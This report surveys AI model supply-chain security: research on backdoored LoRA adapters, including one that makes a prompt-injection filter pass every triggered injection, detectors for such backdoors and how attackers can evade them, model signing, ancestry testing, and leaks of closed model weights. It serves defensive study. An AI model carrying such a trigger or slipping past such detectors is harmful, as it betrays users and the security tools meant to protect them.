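A backdoored adapter can look useful. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, tested adapters that helped Llama 2 7B write code. The clean adapter scored 19.8% on a programming test, and two backdoored ones scored 22.0% and 19.4%. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon in 85% of its answers to questions about OpenAI. The other lowered the average positivity of answers about Joe Biden from 73 to 30 on a 100-point scale.

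*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same project, argues that adapters are more useful to an attacker than whole models, because a language model from an unknown publisher rarely attracts users. Trying an adapter seems to require less trust, since the user supplies a familiar base model and takes only a small addition from a stranger, but the combined model is no more trustworthy than that addition.

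An attacker can also add a backdoor to someone else's harmless adapter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) retested the LoRATK attack by merging a backdoored adapter with ordinary task adapters. Task accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less, so a user who checked only the advertised task would probably notice nothing. The test is weaker evidence about harm, because one of its models refused at most 2% of harmful requests even before the merge, so there was little for the backdoor to change.

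A shared adapter can put a backdoor in a security tool. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. A clean adapter and a backdoored one each classified 95.7% of ordinary test prompts correctly, but when the trigger was present, the backdoored filter let through every injection in the test. If a company installed that filter, it would still work against other people's injections, but the attacker could get past it by including the trigger.

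Image generators are vulnerable as well. The backdoored adapters in *When LoRA Betrays* produced the attacker's chosen picture in up to 99.8% of attempts.

Some harmful adapters have no trigger. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) considers adapters that specialise a model in one field and remove its habit of refusing harmful requests. A publisher could do this deliberately or through careless training. This failure is easier to detect than a backdoor because it shows up in an ordinary safety test, provided someone reruns the test after attaching the adapter.

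As with the backdoored full models, researchers made all of these adapters, so they do not show how many are on hubs.

### Finding a backdoor in an adapter's weights

One advantage of an adapter for a defender is that it contains only what its publisher added. Someone examining a full model has to find the suspicious part among billions of weights.

PEFTGuard was an early attempt to use this. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called PADBench, with 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. They varied the base model, the training method, the task and the type of trigger. PEFTGuard then works in three steps:

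1. It multiplies B and A to get the full correction for each matrix. For Llama 2 7B, with two corrected matrices in each of 32 layers, this gives 64 grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers.
2. It stacks the grids, much as a colour picture stacks its red, green and blue layers.
3. A neural network trained on labelled adapters classifies the stack as clean or backdoored.

Multiplying the matrices B and A first makes the grids the same size for adapters of any rank. A detector trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 96% accurate on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048.

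PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate on types of attack in its training data, but much less accurate on unfamiliar ones. The table shows its accuracy on adapters for classifying news, where guessing would score 50%.

| Unfamiliar trigger | Best result after training on one other type | Result after training on the other three |
|---|---:|---:|
| An added sentence | 61% | 93% |
| Rare words | 57% | 90% |
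| Unusual sentence structure | 54% | 91% |
| A change of writing style | 95% | 95% |

Variety in the training examples probably explains much of the improvement, though Sun and colleagues also changed the training method and averaged several classifiers for the last column. A hub would need to keep adding new kinds of attack to the training set.

The detector also depends on the kind of adapter and the base model. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, it scored 50% on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, but it scored 100% when it had AdaLoRA examples to learn from. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new detector. Training one may be manageable for popular models, since 100 adapters were enough for 97% accuracy in one test.

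PEFTGuard had mixed results against attackers who try to fool it, although Sun and colleagues describe it as robust. They assumed an attacker who could train an identical detector to practise on. Changes that let every backdoored adapter escape detection also made the backdoors fail more than half the time. In a milder case, about 65% escaped, the backdoors still worked 79% of the time and normal accuracy did not fall, which a determined attacker could probably accept.

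A newer detector needs much less information. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each adapter to 20 numbers by calculating five statistics for its correction to each of four matrices in one layer. These statistics include the overall size of the correction and how much a single direction dominates it. The researchers reason that a backdoor links a trigger to a simple response, so it should leave a more concentrated pattern than an ordinary task does.

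They trained a separate detector for each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each. Every detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly. This is promising for a hub because detection does not involve running the model. But the test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the training ones, and the team assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector. Each test also included only 50 clean adapters, too few to show that false alarms would be rare enough for a hub.

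Lelle found that a method for detecting backdoored adapters may work perfectly on one model but not on another. A single statistic calculated from the weights perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the larger model, the random starting values used in training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did.

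Testing for backdoors by running the adapter worked better across models. Lelle's second detector puts varied phrases in front of test prompts and looks for phrases that change the answers unusually often. It was perfect when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. Without them, it caught 83–87% of backdoored adapters and raised no false alarms. The same settings worked on the larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model. But one of the detector's two measures failed completely on a different trigger, so the choice of phrases matters a lot.

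Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, found an even larger gap between the two approaches. A language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights of a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models whose publishers had retrained all the main weights, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When it instead read a summary comparing the outputs of the base and adapted models on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48. The comparison needed only twelve short model runs. Bulut tested mainly one kind of backdoor, which redirected web requests in generated code, and did not test an attacker who knew the method.

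A hub could use a weights detector as a quick first check for its most popular base models. For someone about to install a single adapter, comparing the model's outputs with and without it looks more reliable, and that person already has the base model and the adapter needed to do so.

### Weakening a backdoor without finding the trigger

A user who suspects an adapter should normally discard it, because another is easy to find or train. If that isn't practical, some methods can weaken a backdoor. Sun and colleagues tried three on an adapter that classified film reviews and had a backdoor that worked every time. The best was fine-mixing, which blends the adapted weights with the original model's and then trains the result on clean examples. It cut the backdoor's success rate to 7.2% while lowering accuracy only from 96.9% to 96.1%. Another method removed the backdoor completely but reduced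 accuracy to 64.6%.

Fine-mixing changes the model's weights, which is inconvenient if many adapters share one base. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves both the base and the adapter unchanged. It measures how the base model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, with and without the adapter. This difference is closely related to refusal. While the adapted model runs, the patch pushes its activity in the last eight layers back towards the base model's pattern.

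Making a patch took less than 20 seconds. Across five attacks on three models, it lowered the average success rate from 74–78% to 39–50%, which is still far from safe. Average accuracy fell by about two points or less on the two Llama models and slightly more on Mistral. The tests covered only backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Because the patch works by restoring refusals, it may do nothing about a backdoor that inserts insecure code.

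### Why an adapter is not a copy of its base model

An adapter file contains B and A but not W, and running the adapted model requires all three. Anyone can download W from the developer if the model is open-weight. If somebody posted an adapter for a closed model, downloaders couldn't run the adapted model because they wouldn't have W.

They could not calculate W from the adapter either, because BA gives the change in each weight but not its starting value. A typical adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model also has only about 42 million numbers, far too few to store the model's eight billion weights.

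An adapter taken from a lab could still be a serious leak. Its dimensions would show the size of the matrices it modifies and perhaps the number of layers, and it would contain the results of the lab's own training. It is also small enough to stay under a limit on outgoing data that would stop a large model. But it would not let anyone run the closed model, because that model's weights would still be in the lab.

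An adapter can give a public base model a new behaviour, whoever trained the adapter. Somebody could train one on a closed model's published answers, and the public model might then imitate the closed one in some respects, using its own weights plus the adapter's correction to them.

When somebody folds an adapter into its base and uploads the result, the repository contains a full set of weights, even if it is still titled or tagged as a LoRA. A hub or a downloader can usually tell from the file sizes, since a folded eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes and a typical adapter for it takes up less than 200 megabytes. The upload is an ordinary derivative if the base was public, but if the base was closed, it exposes that model's weights with small changes.

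## Can a downloader tell who made a model and what it was made from?

A downloader can confirm who published a model and that nobody has changed its files since, but only if the publisher signed it. Few publishers on Hugging Face seem to sign their models. Finding out what a model was made from is harder. Most repositories don't name a parent model, and some name the wrong one. Researchers can often identify the parent by comparing the two models' outputs or weights, provided nobody has tried to disguise the relationship.

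### How model signing works

Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a set of model files. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works for models of any type and size.

OMS relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

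Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The publisher's program hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration file and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
4. The publisher uploads the manifest and signature as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
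5. Before loading the model, the downloader's program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose a model has three files, and someone replaces the weights after the publisher signs the model. The hashes below are invented and shortened; a real one usually has 64 characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
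|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4f1a… | 4f1a… | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | b83c… | b83c… | Yes |
| model.safetensors | 92e7… | d05b… | No |

One file makes the whole model fail the check. If the attacker changed the last entry in the manifest to d05b…, the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could sign the new manifest with their own key, and that signature would be valid, so the downloader needs to know whose signature to expect.

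*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, explains that hashing each file separately lets users check only the files they need. This is useful because a repository may offer the same model as both safetensors and pickle.

Hashing the files takes nearly all the time needed to sign a model or check its signature. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed Llama 3.1 8B, whose files total 30 gigabytes, in about 1.5 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes because its 2.3 terabytes did not fit in memory and the server had to read them from disk. At that speed, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take between 20 and 40 minutes. The downloader has to hash the files again, but checking the signature then takes about 6 milliseconds.

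### Signing without a permanent key

A publisher who keeps one private key for years has to protect it, because a thief could use it to sign malicious models. Sigstore, the system that Meiklejohn and colleagues recommend, uses temporary keys instead.

The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that account. The certificate may last only ten minutes. The program signs the manifest and sends a record of the signature to a public log, after which it no longer needs the private key.

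Anyone can read the log, and entries are permanent. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this protects a company against a rogue insider who signs a model in its name, because the company can see the entry. But the log doesn't stop the insider from signing, so it helps only if someone at the company watches it.

The log also gives the publisher a short proof that the entry is there. It combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains. To prove that an entry contributed to that final hash, the log supplies one neighbouring hash from each round. A log with a million entries needs about 20 rounds, so the proof contains about 20 hashes. The publisher uploads this proof with the model, and downloaders can check it offline long after the certificate has expired.

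Meiklejohn and colleagues took the idea from website security. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, which issued certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Browser security experts responded with public logs of certificates, which let a website's owner spot a false one. Sigstore did the same for software after the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

OMS lets publishers use ordinary keys or company certificates instead of Sigstore. This may suit an organisation that already manages its own keys.

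### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed the manifest, and that the files have not changed since. It does not prove that the model is safe or that its model card is honest. An attacker can sign a backdoored model, and an honest developer can sign one without knowing about the backdoor. CoSAI also warns that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

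A signature also can't reveal changes made before signing. An insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing it as soon as training ends and again on publication.

A signature does not prove that the signer had the right to publish the weights. Someone who steals a model can sign it with their own account, and the signature would correctly identify that account. Only the developer could confirm that the release was unauthorised.

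Signing is more useful when an attacker gets into a publisher's account. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which are passwords for programs. Some people maintain hundreds of models, so one token could let an attacker replace all of them. If the publisher signs with a key or account outside the hub, the attacker's uploads will fail the signature check.

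### Converted files and reused names

A familiar name can mislead a downloader. In 2024 HiddenLayer, which later found the fake OpenAI release, reported that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's service for converting older model files to the safetensors format. An attacker could then have altered other people's models during conversion or proposed changes to their repositories under the name of Hugging Face's own bot.

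A conversion service can limit this danger by isolating each job from the others. Signing protects the downloader, because an altered file wouldn't match the publisher's manifest. But a legitimate conversion also changes the file's hash, so the publisher has to check and sign the converted file too. Otherwise downloaders can't tell a good conversion from a bad one.

In September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported that after an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the same name and publish a different model at the old address. Software that still fetched the model by name would get the new owner's files. They found that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues were exposed to this, and Google began scanning daily for models whose original owner had gone.

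Users can protect themselves by pinning a model, which means recording the hash of the version they want and refusing any other version. Pinning needs no help from the publisher, but it only shows that the files match the version the user chose, so the first download still has to be genuine.

A signature also solves the problem if it is linked to the original owner's key or email account. A signature linked only to a username on the hub is less helpful, because whoever re-registered the name might be able to sign with it. A hub that issues identities for signing should therefore never give an old one to a new user.

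### Signed records of data and training

Meiklejohn and colleagues want publishers to start signing models now. They consider the objections that any workable solution would add too much overhead and that the tools are still changing too fast. Their timings are a good answer to the worry about overhead. To deal with the changing tools, they propose that hubs handle signing first, so that developers of model software don't all have to add it at once. This is sensible, since a hub can make signing part of uploading.

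They also want developers to be able to prove things about their training data without publishing it. A developer would first publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the list of data without revealing it. The developer could later prove whether a particular document was on the list without revealing anything about the rest. In a copyright dispute, for example, an author could ask whether a particular book was on the list.

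This proof shows only that the document was missing from the list, and the developer could have trained on data that they left off. Other researchers have designed proofs that cover the training itself, but Meiklejohn and colleagues know of none with a reasonable size and running time for large models.

CoSAI proposes a broader system of signed claims. One claim might be that a model's files have certain hashes. Others might be that a particular process made the model from particular data, or that the model reached a certain score on a benchmark. Whoever makes a claim signs it, and each user decides whose claims to trust.

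A company could then automatically refuse any model without a signed record of its training data. The record could still be false, but the signer couldn't deny having made it, and users could stop trusting that signer. The risk of losing users' trust would discourage false records from an established developer more than from an attacker with a new account.

CoSAI expects organisations to adopt the system in stages, first signing files, then linking each derivative's signature to its parent's, and finally adding detailed records of data and training. Most current signing is at the first stage. OMS has a place for extra information, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues were still planning how to use it to record training data, hardware and similar details.

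### Who signs models, and who checks

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models have a badge on their pages. The company has since adopted the signing format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, as its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes.

Google's Kaggle has tested a system that needs even less effort from publishers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. The hub then checks the signature and displays the result. Someone who took over an account could also get valid signatures, though the public log would record them. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment, so the case study isn't evidence that Kaggle now signs all its models.

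Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits (recorded changes to a repository) with their own long-term keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signed commits for fewer than 2% of models. Python's main package site dropped optional signatures because few publishers used them and many of the signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, the main source of Java packages, requires signatures. Hubs are therefore unlikely to get widespread signing unless they make it automatic or compulsory.

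In November 2026, Hugging Face's *Changelog* listed a new option to log in with a fingerprint, face or security key instead of a password. This makes a publisher's account harder to steal, but it doesn't help a downloader check a file.

Publishers can also add OMS signatures to their Hugging Face repositories themselves. Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had done this for all its Command models there. It is less clear whether larger open-weight developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot sign their releases. A downloader can check one of their models for a signature file, usually named model.sig.

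A signature is useful only if somebody checks it, and common programs for loading models, such as Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp, do not appear to do so by default. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* explains that its NIM software for running models automatically compares checksums, which are hashes that reveal a damaged download, but leaves signature checks to the user. To check the signature, users have to find the model's exact version, download the signature and Nvidia's certificate, and run a separate program.

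Companies that run models on many servers have the same problem. Kliukovkin (2026) studied KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers, in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. When KServe downloads a model from a hub or storage service, it doesn't check that the files are the ones the company approved. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check them against a pinned hash or an approved signer's signature before the model starts. As of July 2026, KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

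Hashing a model should not slow delivery much if it is done during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing the model afterwards added up to 53%, because the computer had to read all the files again.

### Why the original's signature doesn't cover a compressed copy

Many people run a GGUF copy that a third party has compressed, often to about 4 bits per weight, rather than the files the developer signed. The copy has a different hash, so downloaders can't use the developer's signature to confirm that it came from the original.

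The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but the signature only shows who made the copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that someone could add a backdoor during compression and still sign the result. To check the copy, someone independent would have to compress the original in the same way and get an identical file.

Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, and GGUF has no field for some of the missing details. In 148 cases the source material was available, so the main problem was missing information about the compression process.

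The same compression program can turn the same model into different files on different computers. Compression programs choose a scale for each block of weights through a series of multiplications and additions. Some computers round after each operation, while others combine a multiplication and an addition and round once. This small difference in rounding can change the scale, and therefore the file, even though the model works almost equally well.

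The researchers then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories. Using the information on the model cards, they reproduced none of the files at the most common compression level. After they worked out the rounding setting and the compression recipe, they reproduced seven of the eight on one type of processor and five on another. A single rounding setting gave identical files on all the computers they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers adopted that setting and recorded the recipe, independent checks would be practical for many models.

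Recreating the file would reveal tampering during compression. It would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, including one that stays dormant until someone compresses the model, because the recreated file would contain the same backdoor.

### How reliable are the family trees on the hub?

Hugging Face lets publishers tag a model with the one it was made from, and uses these tags to build family trees. The tags are optional, and most publishers leave them out. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 repositories on the site in March 2026 and found family information for 25.8%. Popular models were better documented, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads still lacked this information.

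A tag can also be wrong. *TensorDex* reports that users often copy a description from another repository or edit it in ways that break the record of what the model was made from. The adapter audit by Aharon and colleagues suggests that such mistakes are common, at least among adapters.

If the tag is missing, the text of the model card can help identify the parent. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program searched the cards of 2,055 derivatives for model names, guessed that the first one was the parent, and was right in 54.2% of cases. This method only works if the publisher named the parent in the card.

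Even a correctly listed parent model doesn't show how the publisher changed it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). More than half of the licence entries were empty, and so were more than half of the entries for the method used, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression.

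Researchers trained a program to fill in missing information about how models were derived, using each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of chains of derivatives with a method for each step from 31,795 to 131,788. The program's inferences can be wrong, so the results are more reliable for the hub as a whole than for any one model. The program uses information supplied by the publisher, who could probably cause errors by editing the configuration file.

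### Testing ancestry from a model's outputs

A derivative usually keeps some of its parent's habits. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use this to test whether one model came from another without seeing either model's weights. They give both models the same random prompts and compare the first token of each answer. If f is the possible parent, g is the suspect and T is the number of prompts, their similarity is:

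μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token) / T

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also compare the suspect model with a set of control models. The test reports a match only if the suspect is more similar to the possible parent than to any control, by more than chance would explain.

For example, suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 43% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. With 1,000 prompts, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. With 3,000 prompts, it would occur less than 1% of the time, so the result would count as a match.

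Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80–90% of the true parents, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. Using more prompts found more parents but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up small similarities that had other causes. For example, two medical models trained on similar data may give similar answers even if neither was made from the other.

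The accuracy of reported matches depends heavily on which models serve as controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of reported matches were correct on the more varied of the two sets of models. Two programming models will look suspiciously similar if all the controls are general models.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use multiple-choice questions instead. They look for questions that the original model confidently gets wrong, choosing the same answer whatever the order of the options, and that few unrelated models get wrong in the same way. A shared mistake is better evidence of common origin than a shared correct answer, which any good model might give. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars trace copies through the variations they inherit.

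In one example, where the original was Qwen2.5 7B, a derivative matched its answers on 39 of 40 questions chosen this way, and an unrelated model matched on 10. On 40 random questions, the derivative matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21, so choosing the questions made the two models much easier to tell apart.

Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of the unrelated ones. When models ran under different settings and instructions, it found 93.5% at the same false-match rate. The tester needs detailed access to the original model but only ordinary answers from the suspect model, so a developer could test a competitor's online service.

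A 1% false positive rate is low enough for investigating one suspected model, but searching three million unrelated models would produce about 30,000 false matches.

### Testing ancestry from the weights

If the weights of two models are available, comparing them directly can show much more clearly whether one was made from the other. Models trained separately from scratch start with different random numbers, so weights in the same position end up unrelated. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights only slightly, so most of the original pattern remains.

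*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares samples of models' weights. It samples the same positions every time, so it can compare two models of the same shape number by number. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100–300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes.

One of several ways the tool compares the samples is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers follow the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A compressed copy may therefore be easy to recognise even though its hash is different.

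modelDNA identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives in its main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small, however. These results would be consistent with a true false-match rate of nearly 3% or a detection rate of only 80%. Bin Adil and Aamir also left out two difficult cases. The tool found no match for a model whose developer had added extra layers, and it gave no firm verdict on a compressed model in a format it couldn't fully read.

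It can also estimate the recipe for a merged model. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so a sample from the merged model is roughly the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

Here y is the merged model's sample, each x is a parent's sample and each α is that parent's share. The publisher of Monarch-7B gave its parents' shares as 36%, 34% and 30%, and modelDNA estimated them as 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, modelDNA needs a list of possible parents and can give misleading results if that list is incomplete.

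The following table compares the three tests. Their error figures measure different things, so they don't give a ranking.

| Test | What it compares | True relationships found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | First tokens of answers | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Zhang and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 unrelated pairs |

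A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model shows why such tests need a baseline. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in Pangu's weights and the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen. The score was hard to interpret without knowing that unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Even with that comparison, it was evidence of a relationship, not proof. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore prints the usual range beside each score and reports only that the weights are consistent with a shared origin.

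Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers without reusing its weights, so comparing weights can't detect it. All three tests also work best when nobody is trying to defeat them. Zhang and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues assume that the publisher hasn't altered the model to avoid detection, and Bin Adil and Aamir accept that a determined publisher could hide a relationship from their tool. A match is therefore much stronger evidence that two models are related than the lack of a match is that they aren't.

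## What happens when a closed model's weights are posted to a hub?

When someone posts a closed model's weights to a hub, the owner can complain and the hub can take down the page, but neither can remove the copies people have already downloaded. In the two best-known leaks, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, the weights stayed in circulation.

### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a download link for the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later, and that users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

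People shared the files openly as LLaMA, so nobody had to work out what they were. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy to delete. CyberScoop reported that several such links were soon available, and that someone had asked Meta to add one to its own GitHub page.

Meta filed takedown requests, including a copyright notice to GitHub on 20 March (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, the one Meta had reported and all the copies users had made of it on the site. GitHub did this because the group had more than 100 repositories and Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. The notice did not affect the copies on BitTorrent. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so the leaked models soon mattered less.

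### Miqu, January 2024

The model that appeared on Hugging Face as "miqu" in January 2024 was harder to identify. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in users' early tests it usually matched or beat Mixtral, the French company Mistral's best open model, and that in one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes users wondering whether Mistral had quietly released the model or whether an employee or customer had leaked it.

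Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2. The users' tests had raised only a suspicion until Mistral confirmed the leak. A watermark can help an owner trace a leak if each customer's copy carries a different one, but a hub can't check uploads for a watermark it hasn't been told about.

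Mistral does not seem to have insisted on removal, perhaps because the model was old. The original repository was still on Hugging Face in May 2024. In a thread there titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user argued that it was too late to recall the model and that keeping it up was a statement in favour of open access.

Somebody else had converted miqu to safetensors and uploaded the result. On 7 February, BarraHome reported that copy as "Stolen from Mistral" in a separate thread, *Ethical issue(s)*, but closed the report the same day. The copy was still available in November.

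### Copies made before a deletion

A model can spread within hours. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and withdrew it the same day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. This was a premature release, not a leak, but the copies were just as hard to recall as leaked ones.

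Advance notice of a deletion gives people more time to copy the models. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub used largely for image models, announced a ban on models that depict real people, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that July that users had organised on Discord to save the models and had moved them to another hub.

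Some people now archive models as a precaution, before anyone has tried to delete them. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only BitTorrent site that held 33 models on 30 November 2026, including 23 modified to remove refusals. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy. All of the source repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day. Pirate Face, a similar site, advertises links that "can never be taken down" (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*).

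That promise depends on people continuing to share the files. The 33 models on LibreAGI totaled about 936 gigabytes, less than Kimi K3.1 Pro alone. But people would be more tempted to store a leaked model from a leading lab than most other models.

### An unverified claim from 2026

In a more recent case, which may not be a leak, a Hugging Face user named burner22 claims in *numbat* to have published a saved copy of an unreleased Anthropic model from partway through its training. The page describes about 14 trillion parameters in 772 weight files totaling 7.72 terabytes. It was still up on 1 November 2026.

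The evidence that the weights are real is weak. The uploader won't explain how they got the files. They cite a codename that they say appeared in leaked Anthropic source code in March, a plausible design, and files that are consistent with one another. But anyone who had seen the leaked code could copy the codename, and a program could fill files of the right size and layout with meaningless numbers. The total size is about right for 14 trillion numbers at 4 bits each, which anyone could calculate and match.

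The page's counter showed 5,846 downloads in a month. That many complete copies would total about 45,000 terabytes, so most of these downloads were probably of the small files.

Neither the hub nor its users can easily tell whether the weights are real, because tests of a model's ancestry need a model to compare it with, and outsiders have no copy of an unreleased one. Anthropic could compare the files with its own, but if they were real, a copyright complaint would confirm it to everyone who was still unsure. One of the uploader's suggested ways to load the model also requires users to agree to run the repository's own code. That would be risky whether or not the weights are real, and a supposed leak from a famous lab is a good way to lure people into doing it.

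### What a hub can recognise

A hub can reliably recognise an exact copy by its hash, wherever it appears. For example, the hashes of every model in the LibreAGI archive matched those of the original files on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face already has much of the technology it would need to detect leaked weights. Its documentation describes a storage service that recognises identical data by its content to avoid storing it twice. Hugging Face presents this as a way to handle large files, but a similar comparison could check uploads against a list of forbidden files. A lab could supply hashes of its closed models without revealing the weights, which nobody can reconstruct from a hash. The hub could then block a matching upload before its page became public.

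The weakness of this method is that compressing or converting a model changes its hash. The safetensors copy of miqu would not have matched the hash of the file it came from, although a user would hardly have noticed a difference.

Comparing the weights themselves can avoid this problem, but the hub would need a sample of the closed model's weights, and a lab may not want to share even a small part of its most valuable secret. The lab could instead run the comparison itself whenever a suspicious model appears. It then wouldn't have to share any weights, but someone would have to notice the upload first, and people could download it in the meantime.

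### What a hub can remove

Once Hugging Face knows about a problem, it can remove or disable content and suspend or terminate accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks the rules of online platforms. An owner of leaked weights would normally use the copyright procedure. After a valid notice, the hub may disable the model, though ConductAtlas notes that the uploader can contest this with a counter-notice.

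It isn't settled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program produces them rather than a person. An uploader could raise this in a dispute. It matters less on Hugging Face than it might elsewhere because, as ConductAtlas points out, the company's terms let it remove anything it considers a concern, at its sole discretion.

Suspending an account can be a much heavier penalty than removing one model, because the user may lose access to everything they host on the site. ConductAtlas found no set notice period or deadline for resolving a complaint. Someone who leaks a model from a new account has little to lose, but a mistaken suspension could seriously harm a small company that relies on the hub.

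The content policy also bans malicious code, some kinds of sexual content and the manipulation of likes. In the most serious categories, such as models that could generate child abuse material, users have to reduce the risk before they upload. Hugging Face mostly acts after models are uploaded, and does so inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had left up models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden's voice. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the policy.

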